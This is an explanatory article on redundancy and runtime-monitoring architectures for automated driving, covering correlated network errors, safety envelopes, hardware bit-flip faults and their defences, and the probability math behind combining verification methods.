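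Some faults need a milder response. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a full-size driverless racing car that, depending on the fault, can switch to a more reliable data source, block a dangerous action or stop.

### One channel, or three that vote

A channel is a complete chain from sensor data to driving commands. A car with one channel has no backup if that channel fails, and Drago and colleagues consider this design rarely acceptable at Level 4.

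The classic architecture is triple modular redundancy. Three channels each perform the whole driving task, and a simple voter forwards an output that at least two of them agree on. If one channel plans a path into a wall, the other two outvote it.

Voting works well when every healthy channel gives the same answer, but driving often has several good answers. If a van blocks the lane, one planner may pass it on the left, another may wait behind it and a third may turn off. All three plans are safe, but no two agree. The voter therefore has to accept plans that are similar rather than identical, and it triggers the stored stopping manoeuvre if it finds no similar pair. If the channels often disagree, the car will make many emergency stops even though nothing is broken.

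Two channels can also make the same mistake and outvote the correct one. If two channels have gone silent, the voter follows the remaining one without any check.

In the Doer/Checker/Fallback pattern, the Doer plans the normal driving, the Checker determines whether the plan is safe, and the Fallback stops the car if it is not. The Doer and Checker do not have to agree on a route, because the Checker only has to detect dangerous ones.

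The safety and architecture working group of The Autonomous, an industry initiative, rated this pattern most suitable. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that the group judged published designs qualitatively on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended functionality. The pattern makes it easier to split a strict ASIL requirement between independent subsystems, so the complicated Doer need not meet the highest grade alone. The group named making the subsystems sufficiently independent as a key challenge. TTTech Auto, a supplier that offers to analyse such architectures for carmakers, started The Autonomous in 2019.

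### A missed lorry, step by step

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* explains a version of the Doer/Checker architecture by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. The Doer is called the Primary and the Checker the Monitor, and two identical decision units choose which commands reach the steering and brakes. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h towards a stationary lorry 110 metres ahead, and the Primary's network misses the lorry.

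1. The Primary plans to continue at 90 km/h and sends this path to the Monitor and both decision units. The Fallback, which runs all the time, sends them a path that brakes to a stop.
2. The Monitor compares both paths with its own model of the surroundings, built for example from lidar. The Primary's path runs through a solid object, so the Monitor rejects it. The Fallback's path ends short of the object, so the Monitor accepts it.
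3. The decision units echo back the paths they received, and the Monitor checks that they match its own copies. This exposes a faulty subsystem that sends different data to different recipients.
4. The decision units forward the Fallback's commands, and the car brakes to a minimal risk condition.

At 6 metres per second squared, braking takes 52 metres. If the switch takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 7.5 metres before braking starts. The Monitor therefore has to reject the path at least 60 metres from the lorry, so it has two seconds to do so. A persistence rule that waits for ten frames would take 0.9 seconds of that.

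If the Fallback has missed the lorry too, the Monitor rejects both paths and the car performs the stored manoeuvre. The car also performs this manoeuvre if the Monitor stops responding, because nothing can then approve a path. The danger arises when both the Primary and the Monitor miss the lorry. The Monitor then approves the Primary's path, and the decision units forward it even though the Fallback has a correct plan ready.

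A false alarm stops the car unnecessarily. *The Safety Shell* (2023) argues that existing ways of handling functional insufficiencies during a drive cannot make the car much safer without often interrupting the journey. It proposes several channels and a method of choosing between them so that the car can continue driving more often. In its numerical case studies, this design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available for longer.

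TTTech Auto reports that an exhaustive computer search of the failure scenarios showed that Kopetz's architecture is safe. Such a search can show that the decision units respond correctly when a given subsystem fails, but not how often the Primary and the Monitor will both miss the same lorry.

### Safer, or just quicker to stop?

Drago and colleagues used a mathematical model of a Level 4 highway pilot to compare voting with three architectures related to Doer/Checker/Fallback. The channel-wise version is Kopetz's design. The layer-wise version has one checker for the normal driver and another for the fallback. The third, AD-EYE, has a supervisor that sets limits within which the main channel may drive, but no component checks the fallback.

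| Architecture | If the main channel plans a dangerous path | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | The car follows it | Any undetected error |
| Voting among three | The other two outvote it if they agree | Two channels make the same error, or the last working channel errs |
| Channel-wise Doer/Checker/Fallback | The Monitor rejects it and the Fallback stops the car | The Monitor approves a dangerous path |
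| Layer-wise Doer/Checker/Fallback | Its own checker rejects it and the second layer stops the car | The checker of the layer in control approves a dangerous path |
| AD-EYE | The fallback stops the car if the path breaks the limits | The limits are too loose, or the fallback errs |

Each complex subsystem is assumed to fail once in 100,000 hours on average, and each simple one, such as a voter, once in a million. TTTech Auto's target for the whole system is one failure in 100 million hours, so the architecture has to make the system fail 1,000 times less often than each of its complex subsystems.

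The layer-wise version was the safest over the 35,000 hours modelled, followed by the channel-wise one. Voting kept the car driving longest when healthy channels rarely disagreed. When they disagreed once in 10,000 hours, voting was the least safe design and also stopped the car soonest, because each disagreement led to a stored manoeuvre that could fail.

With no time limit, AD-EYE and the channel-wise version were the most likely to end in a safe stop because they stop early. Voting and the layer-wise version can continue with fewer working parts until a second failure does more harm. However, the model includes no repairs. A taxi that drives 16 hours a day would take six years to reach 35,000 hours, and a sensible operator would repair a broken fallback before then. With prompt repairs, the designs that tolerate a first failure should do better than they did here.

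The model also describes a broken computer better than a network that misses one lorry and works normally a second later. It gives every complex subsystem the same constant failure rate and doesn't include recovery. Two of its five authors work at TTTech Auto, and the parameter values draw on guidelines agreed with the working group. Drago and colleagues call the differences indicative, since nobody has checked them against real vehicles.

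### Two networks, one mistake

All these patterns assume that the channels rarely fail together. If the channels contain networks, this is an assumption about the networks' errors.

N-version machine learning runs several different networks on the same task, or one network on several different inputs, and combines the results. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes the basic rules. With OR, the system reports an object if any network detects it; with AND, only if all of them do; and with M-of-N voting, if at least M of the N networks do. If each network misses 1 per cent of objects and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty scenes, independently of the others, two networks joined by OR miss 0.01 per cent of objects but raise false alarms in about 2 per cent of empty scenes. AND reverses these figures. Two-out-of-three voting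 reduces both rates to about 0.03 per cent.

The word "independently" carries most of the weight here. If two networks each err with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong at once is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two networks each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.01, this probability is 0.0001 if the failures are independent (ρ = 0) and about 0.0031 if ρ = 0.3, which is about thirty times as high. When p is much smaller than ρ, the probability is close to ρp, so adding a second network removes only a fraction of about 1 − ρ of the errors.

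*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports the correlation ρ for pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or small photographs. Networks with the same design and training data had a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 on the photographs. Changing the design or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 on the photographs, but also made the networks less accurate.

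They also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. On the letters where the networks were most certain, the correlation was 1.0, so the pair made practically all its errors together. Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers to mislabelled images. If the rest are real, a monitor that relies on disagreement could miss the networks' most confident errors, because both networks make them.

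Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested detectors on images from a driving simulator. They report how often at least one detector of a pair is right about an object and how often both are. From these two figures one can estimate the correlation, assuming that both detectors err equally often:

| Pair | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Estimated correlation |
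|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 3.8% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, same camera | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, same camera | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD, same camera | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |

Networks from the same family evidently share most of their errors, while networks of different designs can share far fewer. Gottschalk and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their two designs differed by only one extra layer. The estimates combine missed objects with false alarms. A false alarm by one detector counts as an error that the other avoided, so the correlation for missed objects alone could well be higher.

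Even a varied set of networks is only useful if the system can identify which of them is right. With five different detectors, at least one was right in 95.6 per cent of cases, but voting gained little from this. The best single detector, RetinaNet, had a mean average precision of 0.588. Among the standard sets of two to five detectors, the best vote used four and reached 0.609. Voting with all five did worse than RetinaNet alone under every voting rule.

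Developers can also train networks to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a term to the loss function that penalised shared errors. This reduced the average correlation between the networks' errors to zero, but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to treat the errors as independent.

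Another problem is that redundancy may not shorten testing. If the networks' errors are independent, each network needs only a moderately low failure rate, which testers can measure with far less data. But testers must first show that the correlation between errors is low enough, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### A safe distance as a formula

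A Checker needs a definition of "dangerous". One option is a safety envelope, a set of rules that limits what the planner may do, however it arrives at its plans. The best-known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another vehicle sets the minimum gap at

d = v_r t + ½at² + (v_r + at)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

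or zero if the result is negative. The following car has speed v_r, the car in front v_f, and t is the follower's response time. The formula assumes the worst within stated limits. The front car brakes as hard as b_max, while the follower first accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes only at b_min. If the gap falls below d, the follower has to brake.

For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 39 metres. If a wet road reduces the braking the follower can count on to 4 metres per second squared, the gap rises to 79 metres. Cautious assumptions therefore leave gaps that other drivers will move into, but optimistic ones can fail in an emergency. If the car in front hits a wall, it slows far more sharply than any b_max engineers would choose.

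The rule also depends on correct perception. If the front car is moving at 20 metres per second but the network estimates 30, the automated vehicle will accept a gap of 39 metres when the safe gap is 70. If the network misses the front car, there is no gap to check. An envelope can therefore catch a bad plan based on good perception, but it needs a separate source of measurements to catch a perception error.

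Many traffic rules are harder to put into a formula. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) gives the example of the British rule against pulling out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To apply this rule, the car must predict what the other driver will do, which brings back the uncertainty that the envelope was meant to avoid.

### A safe path to the wrong place

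A car can keep a safe distance from other road users and still drive into a closed road. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of fault in a simple highway simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They altered its high-level commands so that it skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted zone or wasted fuel.

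They compared several kinds of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks each command and replaces a bad one with a simple fallback, here keeping to a lane and slowing down. Their own monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. Each method had 108 runs:

| Checks | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a restricted zone |
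|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Driving safety, with a verified backup controller | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Driving safety, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Collision avoidance | 40% | 0% | 41% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The zeros were almost guaranteed, since the driving-safety checks had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. They are still a useful warning against equipping a driverless taxi only with collision checks. The fifth row is more informative. Its monitor detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often reacted too late.

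The best monitor was also limited more by the fallback than by detection. In all 30 of its failed runs, the fallback had taken over and slowed the car in its lane, but this did not prevent the mission from failing. In 24 of them, the car also broke the driving-safety limits. Dense traffic played a part in 21.

Most of these runs used a rule-based planner. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, where a neural network chose the manoeuvres, mission success rose from 28 to 75 per cent. The monitor also rejected up to 11 per cent of good commands in runs without faults, depending on how far it looked ahead.

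### What companies have built or announced

BMW's system, which was in road testing by 2021, has two channels that can each drive the car. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, the fallback channel has its own sensors, driving strategy and vehicle control, and the car can switch between normal operation and three fallback modes. The proofs concern the switching logic and assume that the fallback behaves the same way whatever caused the failure. A network error that affects both channels would break this assumption.

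Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second computer that runs constantly and stops the car if it detects a failure of the first. The car also has backup steering, braking and power, and separate collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop it if the main system misses an obstacle. The design combines a Fallback with a limited Checker.

Mobileye's "True Redundancy" uses one perception system with cameras alone and another with radar and lidar, each meant to be good enough to drive the car. In 2024 the company described a rule for combining subsystems, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Guardian checks whether the Primary's output is valid, and if it isn't, the system uses the Fallback's output. Like majority voting, this tolerates an error in any one of the three subsystems, but their outputs do not have to match.

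Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its driver-assistance system in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a conventional "safety stack". The announcement describes the design but doesn't give the share of dangerous plans that the safety stack catches.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Supporters point out that people drive by sight and that road signs, lane markings and traffic lights are made to be seen. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can fit them to millions of cars and collect more training data. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety, because the car has to select which sensor to use when their readings conflict.

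Different kinds of sensor fail for different reasons, so one may still work when another fails. Low sun can blind every camera facing it but does not affect radar. Lidar measures distance directly, so it can detect a lorry that the camera network does not recognise. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that combining sensor types made perception more reliable in software tests. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, by contrast, a second camera of the same type shared most of the first one's errors.

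Musk's objection describes a real difficulty for a system that has to continue driving normally, since there is no majority when two sensors disagree. The objection is weaker for a system that only needs to stop safely. A Checker can reject a path if any sensor reports a solid obstacle on it, without settling which sensor is right, although this causes more needless braking. A car with cameras alone avoids the disagreement only because it has no second kind of sensor to check them against.

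Waymo's crash record shows that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can do well, but measuring how much the extra sensors contribute would require comparing cars that differ only in their sensors.

### Can anything check an end-to-end network?

The dispute about end-to-end networks is separate, because such a network can also use lidar. Supporters of end-to-end networks argue that a pipeline loses information wherever one stage passes a short list of objects to the next. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" does not show that the person is looking at a phone. They also argue that training the whole system together improves every part for the task of driving, and that developers do not have to write a rule for each situation in advance.

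Critics reply that engineers cannot test or duplicate individual stages if the network has no separate stages. If such a network plans to drive through a junction, engineers cannot tell directly whether it missed the stop sign or detected it but did not act on it. Cheng and colleagues describe some compromises, including networks that turn images into a few readable quantities, such as the distance to the car in front, and networks that plan a path from a given list of objects. A large network can also output a list of objects alongside its path. This helps engineers find inconsistencies, but both outputs come from the same network and can contain the same error.

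Doer/Checker/Fallback can work with an end-to-end network, because the Checker examines only the finished path. But developers then have to build a second perception system for the Checker. If it relies on the same cameras, it can miss what the network misses, as the safeguards of *Guarded Latent TransFuser* did when their map lacked a road edge.

The central disagreement is over how capable the second system, the Checker, has to be. A simple Checker that detects solid objects with lidar or radar could stop the car from hitting a lorry, and engineers would have a better chance of verifying it. But it would not notice a red light, a police officer's signal or a closed road. A Checker that also covered those would need networks almost as capable as the Doer's, and engineers would have the same difficulty proving and testing them.

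## What happens when the chip that runs the network makes an error?

Even a well-trained network can give a wrong output if the chip that runs it makes an error. A neutron from cosmic radiation can strike a memory cell and turn a 0 into a 1, and a worn circuit can corrupt many of the values that pass through it. With either fault, the car runs a slightly different network from the one its developers tested. ISO 26262 treats both as random hardware faults.

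How long the error lasts depends on where the flipped bit is. An error in an intermediate value usually disappears with the next image, because the chip recalculates these values for each image. An error in a stored weight affects every image until the car reloads the network.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many networks use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. An ordinary number in this format has the value

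x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent bits read as a whole number, and m is the fraction bits read the same way. For 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and m is 0. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, use this number to illustrate the worst case, a flip in the top exponent bit. The formula also gives the effect of the other flips:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
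|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |

A flip in a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its value, while a flip in an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two. Division can at worst shrink the number to almost zero. Most weights are smaller than 2 and so have a 0 in their top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous.

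Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, flipped random bits in three image classifiers whose 32-bit number format also has eight exponent bits. A single flip in a weight caused a misclassification in 1.8 to 2.4 per cent of cases, and more than 99 per cent of these misclassifications came from flips in the top exponent bit. Only one flip in 32 hits that bit, so about 57 to 77 per cent of flips there caused a misclassification. Flips in the fraction bits caused none.

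Most bit flips do not change a network's answer, because each neuron adds up many inputs and a small change in one rarely alters which class gets the highest score. But if a flip makes a value enormous, that value dominates the sum, spreads to every neuron connected to it and often grows from layer to layer. The resulting mistake can look plausible. In *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024), flipping one bit in a detector with 48 million weights made it report objects that were not there. In Geissler and colleagues' tests on traffic-camera images, flips in intermediate values most often made the network classify a road user as background.

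It is unclear whether newer types of network are more fragile. Ko and colleagues found that two language models lost accuracy at bit error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than an older image classifier did. But Syed and colleagues found that object detectors based on transformers, the type of network behind language models, withstood bit flips better than older designs. Ko and colleagues applied the same error rate to every bit, so larger networks had more flips in their weights, while Syed and colleagues injected the same number of flips per image whatever the network's size. For a driving model with billions of weights, a fixed error rate per bit is probably closer to what happens in a car.

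### Thousands of random flips and no hazard

Engineers study how such errors affect a vehicle through fault injection, which means corrupting a value on purpose and observing the result. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected 2,400 random errors into the graphics processor running Nvidia's driving system, in three simulated motorway scenarios. In 1.9 per cent of cases, the error changed the commands to the throttle, brakes or steering. The car never came within a metre of the obstacle ahead or strayed more than 80 centimetres from the centre of its lane. Another 7.35 per cent of the errors made the software crash or freeze, which a backup computer would have to handle.

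The driving system recovered because it recalculated everything several times a second, combined several sensors and smoothed its commands. However, 2,400 trials without a hazard are consistent with a true hazard rate of up to 0.125 per cent by the rule of three, and the three scenarios contained few difficult moments.

Jha and colleagues therefore searched for moments in which a single error would be dangerous. Their method, Bayesian fault injection, uses a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each variable is to take a given value when others change. They applied it to Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu:

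1. They simulated a drive without errors and recorded the system's variables at every moment.
2. For each moment and each possible error, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, the Bayesian network predicted the car's speed and direction one step later.
3. From this prediction they calculated the safety margin δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop.
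4. They selected the errors that turned a positive margin into a zero or negative one, and simulated them in full.

In one example, another vehicle cuts in and shrinks the margin from 20 metres to 2. An error then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time, although the same error would have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

Simulating every possible error would have taken 615 days for each scenario. The search took less than four hours and selected 561 errors, of which 460 (82 per cent) led to hazards in simulation. They were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 moments, typically when the system first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. These errors were corrupted outputs of whole software modules, such as a wrong obstacle class, so the 82 per cent figure does not apply to flipped bits inside a network.

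More recent tests suggest that other parts of a pipeline are more sensitive to errors than the network. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested bit flips on Nvidia's embedded Jetson computers, connected to a driving simulator. Flips in the perception network did the least harm, flips in the planner did more, and flips in the controller, which was a conventional formula, did the most. An error in the controller goes straight to the steering and brakes, with no later stage to compensate for it.

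### Choosing the worst two bits

Random tests provide little information about rare, very harmful bit flips. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such flips in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They picked the 100 weights with the most influence on the predicted path, tried flipping their high-order bits and kept the two flips that distorted the path most. They then introduced these flips in simulation, either at a random time or when the car was close to another vehicle or the edge of its lane.

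| Flipped bits | Time of the flips | Too close to the vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Hit the vehicle ahead | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two random bits | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two selected bits | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two selected bits | Dangerous moment | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing, probably because a flipped weight is still wrong when a dangerous moment arrives. The percentages are more relevant to an attacker who can flip chosen bits than to random hardware faults. They are not accident rates for such faults, which would almost never hit exactly these two bits.

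Zhao and colleagues used double flips because standard error-correcting memory detects two wrong bits in the same block but cannot correct them. A car with such memory could therefore stop using the network when it detects the error. If the two bits were in different blocks, the memory would correct both. The results therefore apply to a car without this protection, or to errors that get past it.

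Most of these tests used an openpilot version from 2021. In a smaller test of the much newer version 0.10.3, selected flips still made the car hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5 per cent of runs.

### Correcting memory and repeating the calculation

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits calculated from the data. Graphics processors typically add 16 of these to every 256 bits, enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. This covers the most common memory errors but not errors in the arithmetic circuits.

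Larger memory errors also occur. Ko and colleagues cite a training run at Meta in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 16,384 graphics processors 72 times in 54 days, or about once per 295,000 processor-hours. ISO 26262 allows at most one failure per 100 million hours. Cars mostly use other types of memory, which may fail less often, and a detected memory error need not make the car fail.

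Ko and colleagues' own method protects only each number's approximate size. It divides the possible values into ranges and uses the 16 extra bits to protect each number's range. If a number is in the wrong range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the right one. The method can repair two 32-bit numbers in a block even if every bit in them is wrong. They tested it on an image classifier and language models, not on a driving system.

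A car can also catch arithmetic errors by doing the calculation twice and comparing the results. In lockstep execution, two processor cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues) describes lockstep with some diversity between the cores as the preferred way to meet ISO 26262, but graphics processors are not designed to support it. Engineers can instead run the network twice on one processor, but this takes more time. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) gives the example of a detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per image in a car that allows 33. Running it twice would take 51 milliseconds, which exceeds that limit.

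The two runs must also not fail in the same way. *SafeDM* gives the example of a voltage dip, which can cause the same error in two cores if they are in the same state. Engineers therefore make the runs slightly different, for example by starting one later. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* proposes a scheme that needs fewer computing resources. It gives two copies of the driving software sensor data from different moments. Their outputs should be similar because traffic changes little from one frame to the next.

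When two runs disagree, the car cannot tell which one is right, so it has to repeat the calculation or discard the result. Discarding an occasional result should do little harm. In tests that Yuan and Kurdahi report, a car with a modular driving system completed at least 97 per cent of its manoeuvres when 1 per cent of camera frames were missing. When 10 per cent were missing, it completed only 55 per cent of its overtaking manoeuvres.

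Developers can save money by concentrating expensive protection where errors do the most harm. *VAP* (2024) recommends software checks for perception and redundant hardware for planning and control.

### Keeping values in their normal range

Range restriction works because harmful bit flips mostly produce abnormally large values. Before release, developers run part of the training data through the network and record the smallest and largest values in each selected layer. In the car, the software replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit. If a layer's normal range is 0 to 10 and a bit flip turns a 2 into 1,026, the next layer receives 10. This is still wrong, but the network can usually tolerate an error of that size.

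Chen and colleagues tested the method, which they call Ranger, on six image classifiers and two steering networks. They injected single bit flips into intermediate values and assumed the memory was already protected. For steering, they counted an error as harmful if it changed the angle by more than a threshold, and averaged the results for thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees.

| Network | Harmful flips without Ranger | Harmful flips with Ranger |
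|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |

In one case, a bit flip changed the steering angle from 157 degrees to −46, and Ranger restored it to within half a degree of the original. Ranger did not make any of the networks less accurate, and it added only about 0.5 per cent to the computation. Running everything three times and voting on the result would add 200 per cent.

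The method helped the Nvidia network least because the network's last step converts a number into an angle in radians, which can turn a small error into a large one. Chen and colleagues retrained the network to output degrees, which helped. They also tried limits that cut off the most extreme 0.1 per cent of normal values. These limits reduced harmful flips in the retrained network from 22.5 to 2.9 per cent, but raised its average steering error without flips from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

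Researchers disagree about what to do with a value outside the range. Chen and colleagues found that setting it to zero spoiled the result for three of five images. Geissler and colleagues found that setting it to zero gave some of their best results, with at least 38 times fewer misclassifications, and that replacing it with the limit protected much less well against bit flips in the weights. The evidence from Geissler and colleagues is stronger because it covers three networks and many more images.

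The original method also works less well in transformers, where large errors can spread through layers it does not check. Syed and colleagues extended the checks to these layers in a detector and set values outside the range to zero. When a single sign or exponent bit was flipped, faulty detections fell from as much as 6 per cent to almost none for intermediate values, and to under about 3 per cent for weights.

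No published study seems to have measured range restriction on a current end-to-end driving model. The two steering networks are small and several years old, and Zhao and colleagues did not test any defence on openpilot. Some of the flips they selected were in sign bits. Flipping a sign bit leaves the weight's size unchanged, so the values the weight produces may stay within the normal range.

### The same network twice

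According to *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, redundant runs of the same program should produce identical bits, so any mismatch indicates an error. But if the network never learned to recognise stop signs in rain, both runs will miss the sign and their outputs will match. Adding a third run would not reveal the mistake, because it would miss the sign too.

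| Defence | Flip during the calculation | Flip in a stored weight | Too few rainy images in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | No effect on errors in arithmetic circuits | Corrects one wrong bit per block, detects two | No effect |
| Two runs sharing one copy of the weights | Detect it unless both suffer the same error | Repeat the error | Repeat the error |
| Two runs with separate copies of the weights | Detect it unless both suffer the same error | Detect it if it changes the output | Repeat the error |
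| Range restriction | Limits it if values leave the normal range | Limits it if values leave the normal range | No effect if values stay normal |

A second network with different training may detect a sign that the first one missed. However, the two networks also give slightly different answers when both chips are working, so a mismatch no longer proves that a chip has failed.

Chip errors are easier to deal with because engineers know the correct result, which is what the same network would output on a healthy chip. They can therefore inject millions of errors and automatically count how many a defence catches. This comparison doesn't reveal the missed stop sign, because the network gives the wrong answer on a healthy chip too.

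## Do the strategies reinforce one another when combined?

Prevention, proofs, testing and monitoring each miss some problems, so developers combine them and hope that one will catch what another misses. But the problems that one method misses are often hard for the next to catch too, and the benefit of combining methods depends on how often this happens. Developers could multiply the miss rates only if the methods missed problems independently. In that case, three methods that each miss half of all problems would together miss an eighth.

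### What a second method adds

In 2000, Bev Littlewood, Peter Popov, Lorenzo Strigini and Nick Shryane worked out the benefit of combining different methods of finding software faults. They started from the observation that a method does not miss every fault with the same probability. Let a(f) be the probability that method A misses a particular fault f, and b(f) the same for method B. If two teams apply the methods separately, both miss this fault with probability a(f) × b(f). Averaging over all the faults that the product might contain gives

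P(both miss) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard to find with A also tend to be hard to find with B. If they tend to be easy to find with B, the covariance is negative and the combination does better than independent methods would.

Suppose half of a steering network's faults are gaps in its training data, and the other half appear only when small errors add up during a drive. A dataset review would find most of the first kind but few of the second, and closed-loop simulation would do the opposite. Using both would therefore find most of the faults, while either alone would miss many of them.

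| Method | Data gaps missed | Driving faults missed | All faults missed | All faults missed if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 20% | 90% | 55% | – |
| One round of simulation | 80% | 30% | 55% | – |
| Two separate reviews | 4% | 81% | 42.5% | 30.25% |
| A review and a round of simulation | 16% | 27% | 21.5% | 30.25% |

Review and simulation each miss 55 per cent of faults on average. But 82 per cent of the faults left after the first review are driving faults. A second review misses 77 per cent of the remaining faults, while simulation misses only 39 per cent.

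When a team repeats the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of a, which cannot be negative. Treating the repeats as independent is therefore too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find. The same applies when a company runs ten times as many simulations from the same scenario generator.

In the tests of Ul Haq and colleagues, offline testing found almost nothing that closed-loop testing missed. It flagged only 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures and added just two borderline cases. Experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues showed that simulated and real driving complement each other better.

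The covariance is probably positive for many combinations of methods, because the teams work from the same description of the operational design domain (ODD). If nobody thought of flooded roads, the dataset has no pictures of them, the proofs don't cover them and the scenario generator never produces them. Adding methods based on the same description cannot fix this omission. A method that uses another source, such as accident reports or driving in a new city, might reveal it.

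Learned components can also violate the formula's assumption that developers remove each fault they find without adding another, because retraining can add faults. Two methods that together find nearly every fault may therefore still leave some in the network. The miss rates a(f) and b(f) are hard to measure, but developers could estimate them by deliberately making faulty networks, for example by training one without rainy images, and recording which methods reveal which faults.

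### A backup that might be perfect

The same multiplication works for a network backed up by a simple second channel only if the backup does no worse in the situations where the network has failed. In that case, if the network fails once in 100,000 miles and the backup fails in one dangerous situation out of 1,000, the car should fail once in 100 million miles. But the same situations are often hard for both channels, so the car may fail more often than that.

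In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby described a case in which engineers may multiply after all. Instead of the backup's failure rate, they use the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail in service. They call a channel "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough, and its engineers have analysed it well enough, for people to believe that it may have no such fault. Let p_A be the probability that channel A, the network, fails in a given mile, and p_B the probability that channel B, the backup, is imperfect. Then

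P(both fail) = P(A fails, B fails and B is imperfect)
≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= p_A × p_B

The first line holds because a perfect channel never fails. The second assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails whenever the car needs it. The multiplication in the last line is valid because the situation the car meets in the next mile cannot change whether B has a fault.

If p_A is 1/100,000 and p_B is 1/1,000, the bound is one failure per 100 million miles, close to the American rate of road deaths. By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 miles without a failure to support the figure for the network, but would need 300 million to support the figure for the whole car directly. The evidence for p_B has to come from analysis of the backup. If the assessor can justify only a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect, the bound is ten times higher.

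The argument depends on several conditions:

- Either channel must be able to make the car safe by itself. If the backup brakes but the network can override it, the bound does not apply.
- Perfection covers only faults of design. Engineers have to count broken sensors and processors separately.
- Needless braking is also dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby extended the analysis to such false alarms, which need their own bound.
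- The assessor has to know p_A and p_B, or at least have no common reason for doubting both.

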